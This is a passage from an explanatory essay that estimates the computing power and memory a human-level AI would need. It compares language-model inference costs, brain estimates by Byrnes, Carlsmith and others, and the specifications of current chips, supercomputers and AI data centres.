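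computation per token ≈ 2 FLOP × number of active parameters

A model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 100 tokens a second needs:

2 FLOP × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters × 100 tokens per second = 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s

This covers only running a model whose weights are already trained. A model that learned while working, as a person does, would need more computation if it used the usual training method. Training follows each forward pass through the network with a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. *CWM* estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, for a total of 6 FLOP per weight. If the model in the example learned from every token it produced, it would need 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, which is still within Hall's range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> for mature software.

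*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which uses the rule to compare how much computation long and short answers take, notes that it omits the work of relating each token to the rest of the text. The rule also omits memory size and bandwidth, which limit large models more than arithmetic does.

### Long texts

A language model relates each new token to the text before it through a step called *attention*. The model keeps a record of the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process them again, but it still has to compare the new token with each of them. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on using language models to interpret heart recordings, gives a formula that includes this work. Apart from a small term for choosing the next token from the vocabulary, a token that follows S others costs:

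2N + 4LdS FLOP

Here N is the number of active parameters, L is the number of layers, and d is the width, or how many numbers represent each token inside the model. A standard model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 has roughly 100 billion parameters. Each earlier token adds 4 million FLOP to the computation needed to produce the next one. After 50,000 tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights do. After a million, it takes 20 times as much as the weights, and producing 100 tokens a second would need about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

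Reading takes computation too. By the same paper's formula, this model would need about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to read 100,000 tokens, the length of a fairly short novel. Writing a 1,000-token reply afterwards would take only a hundredth as much. An agent that reads long files and writes short answers therefore does most of its computation while reading. To read the novel in one minute, faster than any person could, the model would need 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which is also Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

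Newer designs reduce the computation that attention requires. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its models merge the records of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, and some layers use only a selection of those entries. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent as many FLOP per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, despite having more active parameters.

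### The size of current models

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so their sizes are known. Both V4 models are *mixtures of experts*, networks that send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion.

The sizes of the leading closed models are undisclosed. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), which tests several models, lists both parameter counts for V4-Flash. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it lists only details available in the public documentation, such as the kinds of input the model accepts and its limits of 400,000 tokens of text handled at once and 128,000 tokens of output. Customers can time a closed model's output, but the speed depends on the provider's equipment and how many other users share it. The table assumes 100 tokens a second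 throughout and leaves out the computation used for attention.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 9.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 9.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Worked example | 100 billion | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
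| Hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

A closed model would need 5 trillion active parameters to reach 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at this speed, about a hundred times as many as V4-Pro. That is possible, but V4-Pro's results suggest that a model doesn't have to be so large to perform well. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, at its highest effort setting, beat GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek inferred from this that it was three to six months behind the leading companies. The comparison dates from the middle of 2026, and those companies have since released stronger models.

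*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running V4-Flash on a single server with four older AMD accelerators, which lack circuits for the 4-bit numbers that make up most of the model's weights.

### What the models can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finished tasks from its researchers without human intervention. (An agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code.) For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

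The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Researchers OpenAI interviewed also complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

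Anthropic, another leading AI company, uses a looser measure. It found that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

AI now does mathematics at a level that very few people reach. On 6 October, OpenAI released research results from an internal model, many with proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. The Rundown AI notes that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

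Tasks that call for judgement are harder for the models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested models on some of these tasks, including designing new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored, and grading philosophical arguments (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models graded arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the models are getting better at designing tests. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

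This uneven mix of abilities is close to what Hall meant by diahuman AI. AI can also do skilled work in many fields with surprisingly little running compute. The strongest evidence for this is DeepSeek's models, which have known sizes and published test results. OpenAI's agents are more impressive, but nobody outside the company knows how many operations each one uses. For more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged at least four, so one researcher's agents may together use several times the computing power of a single model.

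It is less clear whether running models with more compute would supply the abilities they still lack, because gaps in training could also explain what is missing. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to successful ones. This works well when a computer can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America points out that it is much harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. Models do worst on such tasks, which suggests that they lack suitable training more than operations per second.

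### The case for old computers

Hall's benchmark for Minsky's claim that computers were already fast enough is 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. At that speed, the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter implies that V4-Flash would produce about four tokens a second, roughly the pace of speech. A 2007 PC could therefore have done the arithmetic fast enough to hold a conversation using a model that rivals GPT-5.2 at reasoning. But it didn't have enough memory for the model, whose 284 billion weights take up more than 140 gigabytes even at four bits each. V4-Flash also falls short of a human-equivalent mind, so the calculation supports Minsky's claim only for the things V4-Flash can do.

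Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has gone much further, saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982 (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*). He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though he thought getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

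Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, knew of no written argument for these claims and doubted the one about the 286. Processing live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is more than that chip could do. The chip could also address only 16 megabytes of memory, and Byrnes suspected that a mind needs to store more knowledge than that to cope with the world.

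Chess provides a better argument for a low minimum. Byrnes estimates that a neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play better than any human, though people once thought that playing well took all of a person's intelligence. A honeybee's brain, by comparison, has about a billion synapses. Byrnes also quotes Christiano, who thought it conceivable that a mind only as clever as a crow, but designed for science, would do science much better than people. Christiano accepted that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but said it was unclear how much better. However, a chess program can't do anything else, so the small amount of computation it needs is weak evidence of how much a mind that can learn any skill would need.

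### One gaming PC

Byrnes gave 75 per cent odds that a high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. He gave 85 per cent odds that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at no less than a fifth of human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimates are for three years after the method for building such an AI becomes widely known. They therefore assume mature software, as Hall's does, and are of little use for judging what the first working version would need.

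Byrnes started from Carlsmith's mechanistic calculation but chose lower values. He used 10<sup>14</sup> synapses instead of 10<sup>15</sup>, because most neurons have fewer synapses than the large cortical cells people usually count. At 0.1 to 1 spike a second and one FLOP per synaptic event, that gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. He then argued that a program using the brain's methods directly might need only a hundredth as much computation as one that simulates neurons. This made 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s look like a conservative upper limit, slightly above the 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 can do.

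Byrnes admitted that he had no justification for the factor of 100, but in December 2025 he added an example that gives it some support. A programmer who wanted to emulate a 1990 Nintendo games console perfectly struggled to make the emulator run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC. In the 1990s, less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, which had less than a hundredth of the clock speed. However, the programmers of those emulators could tell which details of the console to leave out, and nobody can yet do that for the brain.

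Byrnes also based his case on memory. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as grammar and facts about the world, and that this would fit into 10<sup>10</sup> bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10<sup>11</sup> bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, enough to read all of that knowledge 100 times a second.

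In June 2024 Byrnes corrected this part. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might fit into 3 gigabytes, but Peek also remembered phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes. He also decided he had confused useful knowledge with storage capacity. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds up.

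Byrnes kept his odds the same, although the correction weakens the argument for this PC. The 100 gigabytes would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed. Even a card that could hold it all could read it in full only ten times a second at the same bandwidth. He might answer that a mind doesn't need to consult everything it knows for each thought. People often fail to recall something until a friend reminds them, so most of their knowledge seems to go unused at any given time.

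Jacob Cannell, who has also written about the hardware needs of brain-like AI, raised a different objection to a draft of the post. As Byrnes understood it, storing knowledge more compactly means doing more computation to use it, so Byrnes could not assume both a small memory and few operations. Byrnes replied that the brain, despite its huge number of synapses, doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each operation than a compact language model does. He estimated that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took perhaps 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. He compared this with the 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP that a tenth of the cortex would use in working on one thought for 0.3 seconds, if the whole cortex does 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second.

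GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at 6 FLOP per parameter the two passes take about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP. This makes GPT-3 three times as efficient, rather than ten times as the numbers above imply. A factor of three is too small to mean much when the time for "one thought" is a guess.

Byrnes's main worry about his estimate was that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with far more computation, and still not have found it several years after the first human-level AI. Many forecasters seem to have expected something like this. On the prediction site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median forecast of 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s to run an AI on a par with humans five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considered that more than 3,000 times too high and suspected that the forecasters had assumed no important improvements in algorithms.

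### More computing for harder tasks

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI could affect the economy by automating work, assumes that the hardest tasks take about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for each "digital worker". A digital worker is enough running AI to do as much of a task as one person. That computing rate is 30 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. At 100 tokens a second, it could run a model with 150 trillion active parameters, or 1,500 copies of the model in the worked example.

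Epoch AI's reasoning is that harder tasks need models that take more computation both to train and to run. The simulation numbers all the tasks in the economy from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. For task number i, one digital worker needs:

(training shortfall)<sup>m</sup> × 10<sup>a + bi</sup>

The first part is a penalty for using a model with too little training. It depends on the shortfall, which is the training compute the task calls for divided by the compute of the largest training run so far. If the largest run is big enough, the shortfall counts as 1 and there is no penalty. If the task calls for ten times the compute of the largest run and m equals 1, the running compute rises tenfold. Beyond a certain shortfall, the task becomes impossible, however much running compute is available. The second part is the minimum running compute, which grows exponentially with the task's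 difficulty at a rate set by the constants a and b.

DeepSeek's two models show a similar trade-off. V4-Flash matches the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tests when it can "think" for longer, which means writing more tokens of working before it answers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that even then, V4-Flash knows fewer facts and does worse on the most difficult agent tasks. Longer thinking takes more time unless the machine produces tokens faster or works on several attempts at once. An AI that thinks for longer but has to keep pace with a person would therefore need more operations per second as well as more in total.

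Epoch AI's figure of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> is an input to its simulation, and users can replace it with their own. If 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match everything a brain can do, a program could exist that does even the hardest tasks with a thirtieth of Epoch AI's figure, but Epoch AI was modelling the systems that companies build by training ever larger networks. The simulation also counts *effective* FLOP, which treats better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so the number of physical operations behind the same figure falls as software improves.

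The penalty for insufficient training is one reason early human-level AI might need more computing power than mature versions, as Hall expected. In *GATE*, the first systems able to do a task are often undertrained for it and compensate by using more compute when they run, so the same task needs less compute once developers train a larger model. Even without that penalty, 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s is at least 300 times Hall's requirement for mature software and about 30 times the combined speed of the ten fastest supercomputers of June 2007.

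## Which machines have the arithmetic and the memory

A single accelerator on sale at the end of 2026 does more operations per second than the ten fastest supercomputers of June 2007 did together, although its operations are less precise. Machines that can do enough arithmetic for a mind are common by now, but a machine also has to hold the mind in memory and fetch the right parts quickly enough. Storing one number for every synapse in a human brain takes hundreds of today's best chips, even if one of them could do all the arithmetic.

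### The machines of late 2026

Nvidia's newest accelerator for data centres is the Rubin GPU. The company sells it in a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which is the size of a large refrigerator. Each rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors that work as one computer. On 1 December Nvidia announced that it was shipping more than 1,000 of these racks a month, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). That is more than 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month.

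Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reproduces Nvidia's specifications. Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, which it can read at 22 terabytes a second. It does 33 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers and 4,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, Glenn Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputing hardware, lists 1.2 exaFLOP/s for the whole rack, or about 17,000 trillion operations per second (1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s) per chip.

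The fastest supercomputer on the latest list from TOP500 (2026), published on 16 November, is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China. It scored 2.198 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, the test TOP500 already used in Hall's day. It has 13.8 million cores on about 45,000 conventional processors, with no GPUs, and draws about 42 megawatts, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time*. El Capitan is second, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which once housed BlueGene/L. Only five machines on the list exceed one exaFLOP/s, and the top ten have not changed since June.

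TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners submit a score, and it omits the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates their size in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, an accelerator two generations older than Rubin. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and also serves Anthropic. In August 2026 the site had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, or 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.8 million in early 2027. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

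China's largest sites are much smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They estimated each building's power capacity from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and the mix of chips inside from Huawei's chip sales. By their estimate, the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C does about three quarters of the work of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2. The margin of error is wide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even so, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> 8-bit operations per second, over 70 times LineShine's Linpack score.

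### 64-bit and 8-bit scores

That last comparison makes LineShine look worse than it is. Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, in which a number can take about 18 billion billion values, while an 8-bit number can take only 256. Simulations of the weather or a nuclear explosion need the extra precision because tiny rounding errors can build up over billions of steps, but neural networks can work with much rougher numbers. Multiplying longer numbers takes far more circuitry, just as it takes more work by hand, so chip designers can fit many more 8-bit multipliers into the same area.

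No fixed ratio converts one kind of score into the other, because designers divide the area of a chip differently. On Rubin, the 16-bit rate is about 120 times the ordinary 64-bit rate. Nvidia also quotes a higher 64-bit rate for multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), 200 trillion operations per second, which makes the ratio 20. One Rubin rack's 8-bit rate is more than half of LineShine's Linpack score. Matching that score in 64-bit arithmetic would take between 150 and 900 racks, depending on which of Nvidia's 64-bit figures is used.

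TOP500 also publishes results for HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack that lets machines do much of the work at lower precision. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan came fifth on this test in November 2025 with 3.3 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System*. That is 50 per cent more than LineShine's 64-bit score, but CHIE-4 was not one of the four machines that could then reach one exaFLOP/s on ordinary Linpack.

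The two kinds of score are also obtained differently. A Linpack score measures how fast a whole machine solves a real problem. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine reached about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s. Epoch AI's totals for data centres are theoretical peaks, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, and no program keeps every chip fully busy.

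Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit operations would be precise enough to match a brain. If he was right, the relevant figures for AI chips are the 8-bit ones, and a 64-bit score understates the computing power available to run a mind on any supercomputer whose processors are faster at lower precision.

### Brain equivalents

The table divides each machine's operations per second by four estimates of what a brain needs. The lowest, 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, is the bottom of both Hall's range and Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and 10<sup>17</sup> is the top of his mechanistic range. Sandberg and Bostrom gave 10<sup>18</sup> for emulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons.

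| Machine | Operations per second | At 10<sup>13</sup> | At 10<sup>15</sup> | At 10<sup>17</sup> | At 10<sup>18</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, June 2007 (64-bit) | 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 28 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Top ten of June 2007 together (64-bit) | just under 10<sup>15</sup> | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| One H100 chip (8-bit) | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 200 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
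| One Rubin chip (8-bit) | 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1,700 | 17 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| One Vera Rubin rack (8-bit) | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 120,000 | 1,200 | 12 | 1.2 |
| LineShine (64-bit) | 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 220,000 | 2,200 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Huawei Horinger (8-bit) | 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 16 million | 160,000 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 (8-bit) | 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 220 million | 2.2 million | 22,000 | 2,200 |

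A "brain equivalent" here measures only arithmetic. Colossus 2 could do the arithmetic for 2.2 million minds at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each if all its chips ran at their peak, if its memory could hold those minds and keep up with them, and if someone had written the software. The number does not mean that one mind could use the whole site to think 2.2 million times as fast. A value below one means that the machine would run slower than real time. If a mind needs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, one Rubin chip would run it at least 60 times slower than real time.

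Disagreement about brains matters far more than errors in measuring the machines. It makes the number of brain equivalents in each row vary by a factor of 100,000. By comparison, Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Even the largest site is too small for the more detailed kinds of emulation. Colossus 2 has about a fifth of the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for simulating the brain's electrophysiology. They estimated 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for a simulation that also tracks the chemicals inside cells, which would take more than 4,500 sites the size of Colossus 2.

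Machines and brains can also be compared by power use. Colossus 2's equipment can draw 946 megawatts, or about 430 watts for each 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, before counting cooling. Horinger needs about 1,060 watts for the same work because Huawei's chips are less efficient. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the most efficient large site uses about 20 times as much power to do the same work.

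### Hall's top ten today

Hall thought only about ten machines in the world could run a human-level AI. The fairest comparison with current hardware uses 64-bit arithmetic. By Nvidia's ordinary 64-bit rating, one Rubin chip is a little slower than the tenth machine on the June 2007 list, and two are faster. A full rack does 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, more than twice the total for all ten machines. Nvidia ships about a thousand such racks every month, so hardware of the class Hall had in mind is now an ordinary commercial product.

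For Hall's claim to be true of today's machines, running a mind in real time would have to take around 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, so that only the ten largest sites could do it. That is roughly the capacity of the tenth-largest site in Epoch AI's data, Google's in Pryor, Oklahoma, with about 310,000 H100-equivalents. The data include some projections for autumn 2026. The requirement would be 600,000 times the amount Carlsmith considered more likely than not enough. He did not rule out a requirement that large, but he gave less than a 10 per cent chance to any above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

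Hall's premise that other work already had a claim on the supercomputers' time has held up better, since it is also true of the AI data centres. Three companies share Colossus 2, and Epoch AI warns that operators may split any of these sites among many users and tasks. A human-level AI that needed a whole site would have to displace far more paying work than one that needed a single rack.

### Storing a brain's connections

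All of this assumes that arithmetic is the bottleneck. The simplest reason to doubt it is a sum about storage. Carlsmith's lower figure for the number of synapses in a brain is 10<sup>14</sup>. If a computer stores the strength of each one as a single byte (eight bits), it needs:

10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 1 byte = 10<sup>14</sup> bytes = 100 terabytes

Storing 100 terabytes of synapse data takes 500 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, or about 350 Rubin chips with 288 gigabytes each, which is five full racks. Those five racks can do 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> 8-bit operations per second, 6,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Enough chips to hold a brain's synapses may therefore provide far more computing power than the brain needs.

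One byte per synapse may be more than is needed. Studies that Carlsmith cites suggest a synapse's strength holds about five bits or fewer, which would reduce the total to about 60 terabytes, or three racks. But there are also reasons to expect more than 100 terabytes. With 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the higher figure, the machine would need 49 racks at one byte each.

The sum also leaves out any memory needed to record the brain's wiring. In an ordinary neural network, a weight's position in a grid shows which two units it connects. The brain's connections are far less regular, so a computer might have to store the address of the neuron each synapse leads to. Picking out one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes 37 bits, or about five bytes. With one byte for strength and five for the address, 10<sup>14</sup> synapses fill 600 terabytes, or 29 racks. Programmers could shorten the addresses, because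 most of a neuron's connections are to others nearby, but they would probably still need them.

Slow memory is cheap. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares several kinds of memory. A typical card of flash memory, the kind in phones and memory sticks, holds about 4 terabytes, so 25 cards could store every synapse. But each card delivers only 4 gigabytes a second, so reading all 25 in parallel would take 17 minutes. Five Rubin racks can read all their fast memory in about 13 thousandths of a second.

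The memory attached to a rack's ordinary processors falls between these extremes. Each Vera Rubin rack has 54 terabytes of it, plus almost 21 terabytes on the accelerators, so two racks have room for 100 terabytes. But the accelerators can access the slower memory at only 65 terabytes a second per rack, compared with 1,580 for their own. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much of the brain's data a simulation has to use at each moment. If most synapses are idle most of the time, as low firing rates suggest, a good program could avoid reading much of the data. Even the accelerators' own memory is too slow if the program updates every synapse a thousand times a second.

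### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts proposed measuring how fast brains and computers move information in *traversed edges per second*, or TEPS. The unit comes from a supercomputer test in which the machine receives a huge network of points joined by lines, called edges. It starts at one point, follows every edge to the neighbouring points, then follows all of their edges, and so on until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of edges it follows each second. The test involves almost no arithmetic, and the machine's speed is limited by how fast it can fetch small pieces of data from unpredictable places, often in another processor's memory.

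A brain fits this description well, with neurons as the points and synapses as the edges. Every time a spike crosses a synapse, the brain has traversed one edge. AI Impacts assumed 1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second:

low: 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS

high: 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 2 = 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS

This is nearly the same count of synaptic events that Carlsmith used. But AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) converts the range into 1 to 34 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, or about 550 operations per edge, whereas Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 per synaptic event. The figure of 550 comes from how much arithmetic supercomputers could do for each edge they could follow, not from evidence about synapses. The TEPS figure is therefore more useful as an estimate of how much communication a brain-like program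 would need than when converted to FLOP/s.

Chip specifications give a rough idea of how hard that communication would be. According to Ma and Patterson, the type of memory Rubin uses delivers 32 bytes at a time, even when a program needs only one. At 22 terabytes a second, a Rubin chip can therefore make at most 7 × 10<sup>11</sup> reads a second. If each synaptic event needed its own read, handling the brain's traffic would take between 26 and 930 chips, whereas at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s a small fraction of one chip could do the arithmetic. The true number could be lower, since a program can store all the synapses of one neuron side by side and read them together when it fires, but the estimate also excludes the time messages take to travel between chips.

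Supercomputers can run far below their Linpack speeds when data is scattered. TOP500 reports a second test, HPCG, which solves equations in which most of the numbers are zero. It does only a few operations on each number fetched, so memory and network speed matter much more than in Linpack. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) also ranks LineShine first, but at 0.022 exaFLOP/s, 1 per cent of its Linpack score. Aurora, an American machine that exceeds one exaFLOP/s on Linpack, scores 0.0056. If a mind's program behaved like HPCG, LineShine's 2,200 brain equivalents at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would fall to 22.

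### Memory in language models

The data traffic of a language model is known, and here too memory runs short before arithmetic does. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, explain this by separating the two stages of running a model. In the first, called *prefill*, the model reads its input. It can process all the tokens at once, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory in many calculations, and arithmetic is often the limit. In the second, called *decode*, the model writes its answer. It produces one token at a time, because each depends on those before it, and it has to fetch the active weights again for every token.

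Decoding uses an accelerator inefficiently. A Rubin chip can do about 760 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Generating a token for one user takes only two operations per weight, so with one-byte weights, almost all of the arithmetic units are idle. Batching uses more of these units, but it helps much less when running a single mind.

The imbalance has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson found that from 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They expected the gap to keep widening, and it has widened a little between the H100 and Rubin. Rubin does about eight times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100 but reads its memory only about six and a half times as fast.

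Making the memory larger is also getting harder. Accelerators use *high-bandwidth memory*, a stack of up to 16 memory chips placed right beside the processor. Taller stacks are more difficult to make, and high-bandwidth memory's price per gigabyte rose by about 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory fell to roughly half its 2022 price. Prices of all kinds of memory then jumped in 2026 because of unexpected demand. Engineers used to quadruple the capacity of a single memory chip every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase, which began in 2014, will have taken more than ten.

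Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by putting all the memory on the processor, where it is extremely fast. Language models soon outgrew that space, and both companies had to add external memory.

The second limit in Ma and Patterson's account is the network. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so engineers divide them among several, and the chips have to exchange results many times for every token. Because these messages are small, how long each one takes to arrive matters more than how many bytes the network can carry per second. But designers had built these networks for training, where bytes per second matter more. Adding chips to get more memory can increase the delay, because messages have to pass through more connections.

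Ma and Patterson find that memory is a main bottleneck for most of the recent trends in AI that they list: mixtures of experts, models that think at length before answering, longer texts, and the handling of images and video. The only trend for which they name arithmetic as the bottleneck is a type of language model that drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it.

Of the several proposed remedies, the most relevant to storing a mind is *high-bandwidth flash*, which stacks flash chips the way manufacturers already stack ordinary memory. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as a current memory stack, and deliver data at the same rate. An accelerator with eight such stacks would have 4 terabytes, so 25 accelerators could hold 100 terabytes.

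Flash has two drawbacks that matter more for a brain-like system than for today's models. It wears out after too many writes, and while a finished language model never changes its weights, a mind that learned by adjusting its synapses would write constantly. Flash also delivers data in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, with a delay of several microseconds, so it would be slow at looking up scattered individual synapses. Ma and Patterson accept that accelerators would still need conventional memory alongside flash. Their other ideas are to place processors closer to the memory or directly on top of it, and to redesign networks for short delays. They present all of this as future research, so it doesn't add to existing hardware.

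### Parameters and synapses

The best evidence from AI suggests that an artificial mind needs fewer stored numbers than the brain has synapses. This seriously weakens the 100-terabyte estimate, which assumes it needs as many. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which rivalled the leading models of early 2026 on reasoning tests, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a sixtieth of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. At four bits each, they take up 800 gigabytes, so three Rubin chips can hold them. The smaller V4-Flash fits on one chip with room to spare. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses another large Chinese model, from the delivery company Meituan, with a claimed one trillion parameters, a hundredth of the number of synapses.

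These models hold more facts about more subjects than any person could learn. If knowledge were what fills the brain's storage, a trillion parameters would already be plenty. The brain may need so many synapses for other reasons, such as compensating for noisy neurons. Much of the brain also controls the body and processes the senses, and a mind that works with text could mostly do without those parts. Byrnes reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, estimating that the cortex holds no more than about 100 gigabytes of useful information.

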